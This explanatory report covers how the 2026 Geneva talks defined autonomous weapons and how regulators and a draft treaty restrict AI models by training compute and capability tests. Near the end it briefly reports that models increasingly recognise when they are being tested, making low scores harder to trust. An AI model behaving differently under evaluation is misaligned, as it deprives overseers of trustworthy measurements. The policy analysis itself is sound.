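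The September sentence explicitly requires that the system be able to kill, while the December sentence relied on the word "lethal" to convey this. The September sentence also comes with an exclusion for weapons whose targets people have already chosen, and it loosens the link between a weapon and the sensors and computers that work with it.

### "Lethal"

The word "lethal" comes from the expert group's mandate, and some governments have wanted to drop it for years. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), a statement to the group, argued that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not one of its characteristics. Panama objected that the law of war has no category of lethality, since it protects civilians from injury as well as death.

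According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair proposed on 31 August 2026 to add "with lethal force" to the main sentence because some delegations would not accept the paragraph otherwise. Panama asked whether a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb would then fall outside the text. Russia wanted a reference to death but asked what "lethal force" meant and suggested "with lethal consequences" instead.

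China wanted the definition to cover only a system "designed primarily to cause death to persons". This would exclude, for example, a device for lighting up a battlefield that might hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances. India had also proposed the words "designed to". The chair rejected these tests of purpose, recalling that the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun had turned out to be very effective against tanks.

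Before the group adopted the report, he read into the record that the paragraph depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design, according to a second United Nations transcript. On this reading, the word "lethal" excludes very little. For example, a gun built to shoot down unmanned drones is covered if it can also kill a person.

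The final wording is less clear than the chair's explanation. On 31 August he argued against describing a result in the main sentence, because nobody knows whether a weapon will kill until someone has used it. The adopted sentence still describes a result, "loss of life", and only the words "capable of" keep the definition from depending on a weapon's actual effects. A government that wanted a narrower reading could stress the word "results".

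### "Identify, select and engage"

To engage a target means to attack it, and no government in the talks has proposed another meaning. The other two verbs have been much harder to settle. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, traces how the group kept changing them.

| Text | What the system does without a person |
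|---|---|
| Conclusions of 2019 | Identification, selection *or* engagement |
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage |
| May 2025 | Select and engage |
| December 2025 and later | Identify, select *and* engage |

If a definition joins the verbs with "or", it covers a system that performs any one of the three functions, whereas "and" limits it to systems that perform all three. Some delegations wanted "or" to avoid loopholes. Others feared that it would restrict weapons they already own and use lawfully. Their critics answered that under "and", a government could exclude a system by having someone rubber-stamp the targets the machine proposes, since the machine would no longer select them.

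In May 2025 the chair removed "identify", reasoning that selecting a target includes identifying it. Some governments objected that these are separate phases, and that merging them blurred the boundary with weapons the group was not discussing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had itself merged the two in 2015, then proposed restoring "identify" and defining it as scanning the system's surroundings and matching a person or object to a preset profile. *Make It or Break It* (Varella 2025) reports that delegations discussed the ICRC's wording on the last day of the September 2025 session. The December text restored "identify" without the definition.

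Sari finds that delegates have used "identify" in at least five senses. Suppose an army is looking for enemy rocket launchers. To identify one could mean:

- noticing that some object is there;
- recognising the particular launcher that the crew had been told to hit;
- matching a vehicle to a stored description of launchers;
- writing that description beforehand;
- concluding that the vehicle is a lawful target.

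A machine can do the matching, but people write the description before anyone switches the weapon on.

The word "select" is also hard to define. Under NATO's procedure for planned attacks, political leaders first approve the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts then find and study possible targets, and officers check the intelligence and whether an attack would be legal. A commander ranks the targets that pass and approves a list, and the crew confirms each target again just before firing. Each stage removes some candidates, so selection is a series of choices that different people make over time.

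An autonomous weapon takes over only near the end of the targeting process, when it searches for targets in a category that people have chosen. Sari doubts that any deployed weapon could carry out the whole process today. The case commentators cite most often is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small attack drone that forces in Libya reportedly used in 2020. A United Nations panel credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari notes that the panel's account does not establish that the drone performed the earlier stages itself.

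He concludes that identification and selection are never fully automatic, even in a weapon that everyone would call autonomous. He would return to the phrase "select and engage", with "select" covering identification, and focus on which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine.

That division has legal consequences. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular object under attack. An operator who launches a weapon to attack "any rocket launcher" cannot have finished verifying, because nobody has yet found the vehicle it will attack, which may turn out to be a lorry. The ICRC suggests that the operator must finish verifying before launch. If both are right, launching such a weapon would usually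 be unlawful.

Sari's proposal is clearer than the three verbs, but it doesn't fully address rubber-stamping. Someone who approves each target in two seconds has still intervened, however broadly a treaty defines selection. The drafters would have to specify how much the person must know and consider before approving.

The text also leaves out software that only recommends targets, such as Israel's Habsora, because a person has to order the strike. The August 2024 draft included a phrase about supporting the three tasks that might have covered such software, but it was removed three months later.

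### "Without intervention by a human"

People design every weapon and somebody decides to use it, so a definition of an autonomous weapon has to establish which human actions count as intervention. Under the 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a system is autonomous if, "once activated", it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Only what an operator does after activation therefore counts as intervention under this definition.

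The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons more briefly, as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". This wording does not mention activation, so a reader has to infer that launching the weapon does not count as intervention. Like the American definition, it does not use the word "lethal".

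The December text from Geneva addressed timing by referring to intervention "in the execution of these tasks". The September text drops that phrase and refers to the person operating the system. It also uses the word "capable", so an automatic gun probably still meets the definition when a sailor is watching it and could switch it off, because it can work without him.

The directive has a separate category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are intended to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Geneva's exclusion has much the same effect, but it depends on what the people behind a particular attack decided rather than on what the weapon is intended to do.

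Delegates argued at length over where to put the word "specific" in this exclusion. The chair proposed "specific group of targets". Bangladesh, Panama and others preferred "group of specific targets", because a person would then have to choose each target in the group. Bangladesh feared that under the chair's wording a system could pick individual targets from a broader category. Mexico wanted to delete "group of".

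The chair kept his wording but recorded an explanation of it. The personnel must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. If they have only named a class of objects and the system decides which ones to attack, the definition still covers the system. This answers much of Bangladesh's objection, provided that later negotiators respect the explanation, which is not part of the definition's text.

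Ireland raised another difficulty with the exclusion, which is that an operator's original judgement about the target becomes less reliable the longer the system operates and the farther it travels. The chair suggested that people should also have to determine "the moment of engagement", to deal with weapons that lie dormant for long periods. Singapore replied that nobody who launches a missile or torpedo at a moving target can know exactly when it will strike. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances of engagement", which would account for changed conditions without requiring an exact time.

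### Four weapons

The table applies the four wordings to a ship's defence gun, a loitering munition, a homing missile and a landmine.

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | Geneva, December 2025 | Geneva, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun on a ship | Autonomous | Autonomous | Covered | Covered, since it can kill |
| Harpy loitering munition | Autonomous | Autonomous | Covered | Covered |
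| Homing missile fired at one chosen radar | Semi-autonomous | Probably not autonomous | Disputed | Not covered |
| Landmine | Probably not autonomous | Unclear | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 against missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. It searches for targets, detects them, assesses the threat, tracks, fires and checks the result without input from the crew during the engagement. In 2018 the United Kingdom argued that such a gun detects targets by criteria that people have set, but does not select them by its own reasoning. That interpretation would exclude almost every weapon now in service from the definition. It is also hard to reconcile with the chair's explanation, since a crew that switches on Phalanx has specified only a class of targets.

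Phalanx can fire at aircraft with people on board, so it meets the lethality condition too. Czechia had asked the group not to automatically include such defences, because they have to react to incoming weapons within moments. The September text does not exempt them.

Including these weapons in the definition would restrict navies less than it seems, because the December text did not ban everything it described. It prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and for the rest it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits on targets, area and duration. A gun that fires only at fast objects approaching a warship at sea could meet those conditions. An overly broad definition therefore does much less harm in an agreement like this than in a complete ban.

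The Israeli Harpy is the clearest case, and all four wordings cover it. Its crew sends it to an area, where it circles and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without human approval. People choose the area and the category of target, but not the particular radar it attacks.

A homing missile fired at a particular radar follows that radar's emissions to improve its aim, but it does not choose among targets. The December text did not clearly exclude it, since a weapon could still fit the description if a person had only set the target's parameters. At the first session of 2026, some delegations warned that the draft could cover homing and fire-and-forget missiles, and the March text added the exclusion for chosen targets.

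A crew can also fire some of these missiles with wider settings that let them attack any target of a certain type in a search area, much as a Harpy does. The same missile could fall outside the September text in one attack and inside it in the next, even though its capability has not changed. An inspector who found it in a depot could not classify it, because the text starts with a test of capability but its exclusion depends on how the weapon is used.

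A landmine explodes when a person or vehicle comes near or touches it. Sari does not count this as autonomous selection, because the mine does not compare or choose between targets. The United States has added that another CCW protocol already regulates mines. It is less clear whether the ICRC's definition covers them. A mine applies force without human intervention, but reacting to a footstep may or may not count as selecting a target. A mine whose sensors recognised tanks and ignored lorries would be harder to exclude under any of the four definitions, since it would match objects to a profile as the Harpy does.

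### "Characterization" and "definition"

The expert group calls its paragraph a "working characterization", and its chair corrected anyone who expected more than that. Czechia said the aim was to identify the systems under discussion, not to establish a legal definition. Ireland thought it futile to look for watertight wording before negotiations began. Stop Killer Robots had similarly asked states in 2025 to keep the existing broad description and leave the definition to treaty talks.

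Turkey accepted the paragraph for the opposite reason. It called the characterization descriptive and said for the record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. The looser term therefore suited both Turkey, which wanted no treaty, and governments that wanted one soon.

The ICRC (2026) nevertheless called the draft paragraph a "workable and principled definition" in an August working paper, and warned against narrowing it because every later provision rests on it. The prohibitions and requirements do apply to whatever the paragraph describes, so it sets the scope of the rules under either name. France pointed out that a weapon outside the paragraph still has to comply with the law of war. Leaving a weapon out would therefore not make its use lawful, but it would free its users from the additional requirements, such as limits on how long and how far it may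 operate.

### Consensus without agreement

In October 2026 Sari asked in EJIL: Talk! whether states had reached consensus without agreement. He welcomed the report as a diplomatic breakthrough but called its formula a mixed success, because it does not settle questions that are likely to return in negotiations.

His main example is the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". The older phrase suggested that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted as part of the system under that reading. The newer phrase could cover the station, because it does operate together with the battery, at least loosely.

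The problem grows when armed forces connect many sensors, computers and weapons in one network. One sensor may detect a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and the nearest launcher may fire. The combination can be different for the next target. Sari argues that under the September wording, it is not always possible to say in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon.

He adds that the word "capable" might bring in equipment merely because it could contribute to an attack, so governments might have to review ordinary sensors under Article 36, the rule on legal reviews of new weapons. This part of the argument is weaker, because the sentence requires the combination as a whole to be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A radar that can only identify targets does not qualify alone, but it could still count as part of a system that does, and governments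 would have to decide whether to review it.

The chair said that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. The debate gives some reason to doubt this. The United Kingdom preferred "operate together" because the old phrase had no settled definition. Mexico considered the old phrase crucial because it made clear that the parts need not be physically joined. Australia understood that the text was not meant to cover software that only supplies information to an autonomous weapon. All three could accept the final sentence while expecting it to cover different equipment.

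Sari's criticism applies to some parts of the paragraph more than others. Before the group adopted the report, the chair stated an interpretation of the parts on design and groups of targets, much as the American delegation explained in 1972 what it meant by testing "in an ABM mode". Negotiators can at least start from those interpretations. The chair's statement contains no comparable explanation of the boundaries of a networked weapon.

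### The Geneva outcomes of 2026

On the final evening, the expert group's chair proposed to "stop the clock" so that delegates could complete the report, which is not binding. According to Human Rights Watch, the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. In the Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, complained that states had substantially diluted three years of work in the last hours.

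According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, predictability or explainability. It mentions only the law of war where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. The December draft had required states to take its rules into account when designing and developing weapons, and removing that requirement was a loss for supporters of a treaty, regardless of what happened to the definition.

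Support for negotiations had grown. By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. In October the First Committee of the General Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. Before the CCW's review conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch them.

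The conference ended early on 21 November without doing so. It gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

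About 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which says Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says Russia and the United States opposed the rules because they want more freedom to develop such weapons. Both governments say they favour national guidelines over an international treaty.

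The reported motive is plausible, although critics of the two governments have an interest in promoting it. Both governments had accepted the description of the weapon in September, so in November they were resisting a commitment rather than the wording. Turkey's statement gives a more specific idea of what a producer of such weapons wants to protect. Turkey said that nothing in the report should limit legitimate research and industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data.

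The conference's Swiss president said that the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate. The experts will therefore have to revisit the description of an autonomous weapon, because obligations will depend on it. The CCW still decides by consensus, so a single government can block the description they propose.

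## Defining restricted AI by computing power

Governments at the Geneva talks describe an autonomous weapon by its functions, and they still disagree about when a machine "selects" a target. Lawmakers who want to regulate general-purpose AI models have mostly used a number instead, the total arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. This total is called training compute. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. FLOPS means operations per second, a measure of speed. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, even official documents confuse the two.

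### Why drafters count operations

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, which makes it hard to restrict models by their abilities, as many drafters would prefer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives this as the reason for counting the operations used in training instead. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also accepts the count as an indirect but practical proxy, and adds that tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

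A developer can calculate the number of operations needed to train a model in advance. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the standard formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The developer chooses N and D before training starts, so a government can require a declaration before the model exists.

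Large runs also need large data centres. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at half their top speed, take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, finishing 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 11,700 chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre of 10,000 such chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. A run of 10^25 operations in 100 days would need about 1,170 chips, which falls in the uncertain range.

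Training compute is a proxy measure, like missile range in the INF Treaty. But range is a property of the missile itself, and inspectors could also measure a missile in front of them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors detected neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable method for detecting harm from an AI system before it happens. A finished model is a file of numbers that gives only a rough idea of how many operations were used to train it, so officials have to check the count during training or from records.

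Missile range is also a more stable measure than computing power. A missile that flies 1,000 kilometres today will fly about as far in ten years, but developers learn to build better models with the same number of operations.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

The table sets out the main European and American thresholds, along with those in the draft treaty.

| Rule | Operations | What follows | Status |
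|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | More than 10^23, if the model can generate language | Documentation and copyright duties | In force |
| EU AI Act: "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 | Evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for training mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | In effect from October 2023 to January 2025, then revoked |
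| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million | In force |
| Draft treaty: monitored runs | More than 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run | Proposal |
| Draft treaty: further training of older models | More than 10^23 | Ban | Proposal |
| Draft treaty: any training run | More than 10^24 | Ban | Proposal |

The European threshold creates only a presumption. Under the AI Act, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Providers can contest this presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The duties in the table for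 this class come from *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (The Star, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The executive order that set the US federal threshold has been revoked, but California's law still uses the same figure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that US rules on investment abroad also count training operations.

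The choice between 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations strongly affects which models a rule covers. Rahman reproduces Epoch AI's estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. If these are right, both models exceed the European threshold and neither reaches the Californian one, although GPT-5 is far more capable. The draft treaty would have banned both, along with China's DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above their limit by mid-2025. They set it low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and they wanted a margin for better methods.

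The draft also specifies how to count operations, as the INF Treaty specified how to measure range. Chips can use numbers of different precision, and a calculation on 8-bit numbers requires less work from the chip than one on 16-bit numbers. The draft counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve the total by switching to 8 bits.

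The parties must also agree on which activities count toward the computing total. The recital to the AI Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, includes initial training, fine-tuning before release, and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. The draft treaty counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters. Generating synthetic data does not, so the European count is broader on this point, although the treaty's inspectors would have access to the data used in any monitored run.

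### How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date

If a dangerous ability needs 10^25 training operations this year, and better methods divide that requirement by the same factor r each year, it will need 10^25 / r^t operations after t years. The table uses two values of r and shows how long the training would take on 16 H100 chips, the largest group that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, at the speed given earlier.

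| Years from now | Threefold gain a year | Time on 16 chips | Sixfold gain a year | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 20 years | 10^25 | 20 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 years | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 years | 2.8 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9 months | 4.6 × 10^22 | 5 weeks |

After one year, a developer could therefore reach the same ability while staying well below the EU threshold. After three years, the computing power needed would be below the level banned by the draft treaty in both cases. These times ignore faster chips, which would shorten them, and the limited memory of a small cluster, which might lengthen them or make the training impossible.

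The threefold rate is the better supported of the two. Scher and colleagues take it from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. It is a historical average, so it can mislead in any particular year. In the same study, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving. At the threefold rate, that is nearly two years of progress at once. An average for language models may also be wrong for a specific ability, such as finding flaws in software.

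The sixfold rate is an assumption about faster progress, included in the table to test how much the answer depends on the rate. Doubling the yearly gain from threefold to sixfold makes the requirement eight times smaller after three years. If a drafter knows only that the rate lies somewhere between the two, the appropriate limit for that year could fall anywhere within an eightfold range.

Governments also disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the systemic-risk class is meant for the most advanced models at a given time. As developers use more computing power for training, ordinary models pass 10^25 and the class grows. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass the threshold within months and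 that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Bertuzzi had reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies.

A treaty meant to prevent a particular danger would need to lower the threshold instead, because the same ability takes fewer operations each year. The Commission must amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch a fixed level of ability, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the leading models, so the drafters have to choose the aim before experts can update the threshold.

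### What the count misses, and what it catches by mistake

A trained model can become more capable if its user spends more computing power on each answer, letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and keep the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 if extra computing at the time of use makes up the difference. Ansari finds that the European, American and British regimes he compares all impose duties based on the computing power used in training, and none based on the computing power spent in use.

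*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including computing at the time of use in any measure of performance. That would describe capability better, but it would give up the main advantage of counting only training compute, which is that the total can be estimated before a model exists. Nobody knows that early how much computing each user will apply to a question, and the amount can vary between questions.

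Software around a model can also make it more capable, for example by giving it tools and memory. The draft treaty does not treat this as training, because the model's parameters stay the same.

Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular task, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The draft treaty's separate limit of 10^23 for older models is 1 per cent of the European threshold of 10^25, so it would still permit ordinary fine-tuning of a model at that threshold, but inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22. Scher and colleagues included the separate limit because developers have released many large models for anyone to download, and no treaty can recall the copies.

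Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates another gap. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with far fewer operations. The Commission's guidelines close part of this gap by also counting the computing used to train the original model, so a distilled version of a general-purpose model is still treated as general-purpose. This is straightforward when one company owns both models, but a company that trains on a competitor's answers may not know how many operations the competitor used. An official could also find it hard to find out where the answers came from.

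Rahman thinks a well-funded developer could also split a large training run among many small sites. Rahman's recommended countermeasures include encouraging whistleblowers, tracking chips, and registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

A computing-power threshold can also catch harmless models. A large model for forecasting the weather or transcribing speech may take as many operations to train as a chatbot. The EU corrects for this by adding a capability test. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reproduces a Commission statement that general-purpose models are those above 10^23 operations that are also "capable of generating language". Digital Magazin gives weather forecasting and transcription as examples of specialised systems that fall outside the class.

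The draft treaty would correct this problem with exemptions. Its technical body could authorise larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China objected. These exemptions would bring back a purpose test, so inspectors would need to check that a medical model had not become a general-purpose one. They could examine the training data, which is better evidence of purpose than the outside of a satellite.

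The revoked executive order set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for models in general, so it covered smaller models in that field.

These errors do less harm under the European law than they would under the treaty. A company whose harmless model crosses 10^25 can contest the classification or carry out the evaluations, and the Commission can bring a dangerous model below that threshold under the same rules. Under the treaty, the same errors would stop the harmless training or leave the dangerous training unrestricted. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for deciding which models to examine, but cannot govern what happens after training. The draft treaty goes beyond using them to select models, since it assumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

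### Lower limits and limits on chips

One answer to rising efficiency is to keep lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly, guided by tests of ability. If a model reached a given score with fewer operations than any earlier model, the panel would lower the threshold. The tests would not have to reveal every danger, because the panel would use them only to adjust the threshold.

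The draft treaty allows quicker changes. The director-general could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could block approval. Agreement between two rivals can also be slow, as it was over the wording of the ABM Treaty.

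If training efficiency triples each year, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10^24 operations to 10^22 in a little over four years to cover the same abilities. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it would have to fall that far in about two and a half years. Sixteen H100 chips can perform 10^22 operations in a week, and Scher and colleagues chose that level for monitoring partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

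A limit on chips supports the limit on operations. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. An unmonitored group of chips at the limit would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. The limit would also help regulate the computing used to run models, because inspectors would know where most of the chips were. They could, for example, require slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, such connections allowed people to run existing models but not to train large new ones.

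Chips are easier to track than models because Nvidia designs most AI chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. But the parties would still have to define an AI chip. The draft covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations" and hardware that its owner could adapt to the same work. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so they rely on the total speed of a cluster instead. This avoids arguments about individual chips, but it also covers military and intelligence data centres that have nothing to do with AI. The draft would allow less intrusive checks at such sites, which other parties might consider unfair.

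Rules on use remain much weaker. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models, and found that some commercial technology already exists for fifteen. He rated none of them adequate against a state determined to evade them. Scher and colleagues say that controls would have to be more invasive once someone had trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously pose that problem, but that judgement becomes harder to rely on as models improve.

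### An agreement to declare large runs

A more modest agreement would use the count only to give warning of large training runs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, examines a hypothetical agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations on "covered chips", and would prohibit undeclared ones. A joint technical office would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and could ask for access if the evidence did not match.

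Daley assumes that both governments want to avoid being surprised. A government that expected a small lead in AI to become a permanent advantage would have less reason to sign, whatever the threshold.

The computing threshold in the agreement would largely determine how the two sides could check compliance. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days occupies about 11,700 H100 chips, which intelligence services can probably locate for themselves. A run of 10^24 operations in the same time takes about 117, which might sit in a building full of commercial servers. A lower threshold would give earlier warning, but each side would then depend much more on the other's records and on being allowed into its data centers.

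That access is sensitive. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a laboratory has, how it connects them, how busy they are and what they are calculating. The answers could also show how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which sites serve its armed forces. Coe and Vaynman identified this conflict between detecting cheating and exposing secrets. Daley argues that each side would therefore restrict what it shared, the other would demand more because it was still uncertain, and those demands would renew the fear that led to the restrictions. Better analytical tools would help inspectors detect a hidden run but would also let them extract more secrets from the same records.

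Rising efficiency would make this cycle worse. A training run that stayed under the computing threshold could produce a model that the parties had wanted to know about in advance. If they lowered the threshold to compensate, they would have to inspect smaller and more numerous sites. They could keep inspection manageable by leaving the threshold alone, but the warning it provided would become less useful each year.

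Technical experts cannot make this choice alone. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to support a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes. An AI agreement could similarly leave out small runs. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to treat every conceivable way of evading it as proof that nobody can verify it, so he wants the parties to agree beforehand which threats the checks must detect and how reliably.

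Daley also proposes designing the checks to show only whether a country is complying, using evidence that the inspected country can audit. Measuring computing power suits this approach better than testing a system's abilities, since a chip might use cryptography to confirm how its owner had used it without revealing the training method. Daley concedes that nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a determined state.

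The checks would also have to detect a run while it was under way, because a warning would come too late once someone had copied the model. Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and governments to start testing possible methods together before they negotiate. He takes the idea from the scientists who prepared the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but their work took two decades. At a threefold gain in efficiency each year, the operations needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 81 in four years.

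## Defining restricted AI by capability, purpose or conduct

A count of training operations measures how much computation went into a model, but not what the model can do or what its owner wants it for. Drafters who find the count too crude can restrict AI systems by what they can do in tests or by their purpose. They can also restrict the research that leads to stronger systems, or restrict what governments do with AI systems without restricting the systems themselves. Negotiators have tried similar versions of all these approaches for satellites and attack code.

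### What a system can do

A capability threshold starts from a task a government fears AI could perform, such as breaking into a network through an unknown flaw. Evaluators turn the task into a test and set the score above which the rule applies. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, want such tests to determine American export limits. They divide a test into four parts: the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. For hacking, evaluators might put the system in a sealed environment with programs that have known flaws, then record how often and how quickly it produces a working exploit. They would also have to decide whether it may read the programs' source code.

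The choice of task matters as much as the score. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark tests whether a model knows hazardous facts about biology, chemistry and computer security. Gupta and Reddie object that a model can answer detailed questions about a chemical weapon's ingredients and still be unable to design a workable way to make it.

Results also depend on how evaluators prompt and equip the model. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) prefer to assess the whole system, including its tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again after a failure. A model that fails a hacking test when it has to answer at once may pass if it can run its exploit, read the error message and correct the code. Two laboratories can therefore report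 different results for the same model without either making a mistake.

A model that fails a test 100 times in a row may still succeed if it is tried more often. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the highest chance of success per attempt, p, that fits this result satisfies (1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which makes p about 3 per cent. If p were that high, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators would need to see about 10,000 failures in a row to show, at the same level of confidence, that the attacker's chance was below 3 per cent.

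Better equipment or further training could raise p again after the test. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, concludes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. He adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes a low score harder to trust. A test can therefore show that a system has an ability but not that it lacks one.

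The ABM Treaty's rule on tested interceptors had a similar limit, but each superpower could at least watch the other's missile tests. Outsiders cannot watch a laboratory's tests this way, and Gupta and Reddie warn that evaluators often depend on the companies for access.

Defining space weapons by capability failed because the definition covered too much. Capability tests for AI have the same fault, and it can also be unclear whether an AI system has the capability at all, which was rarely in doubt with satellites. These tests are therefore better for choosing which systems officials should examine, where a mistake wastes some time, than for deciding which systems a treaty bans.

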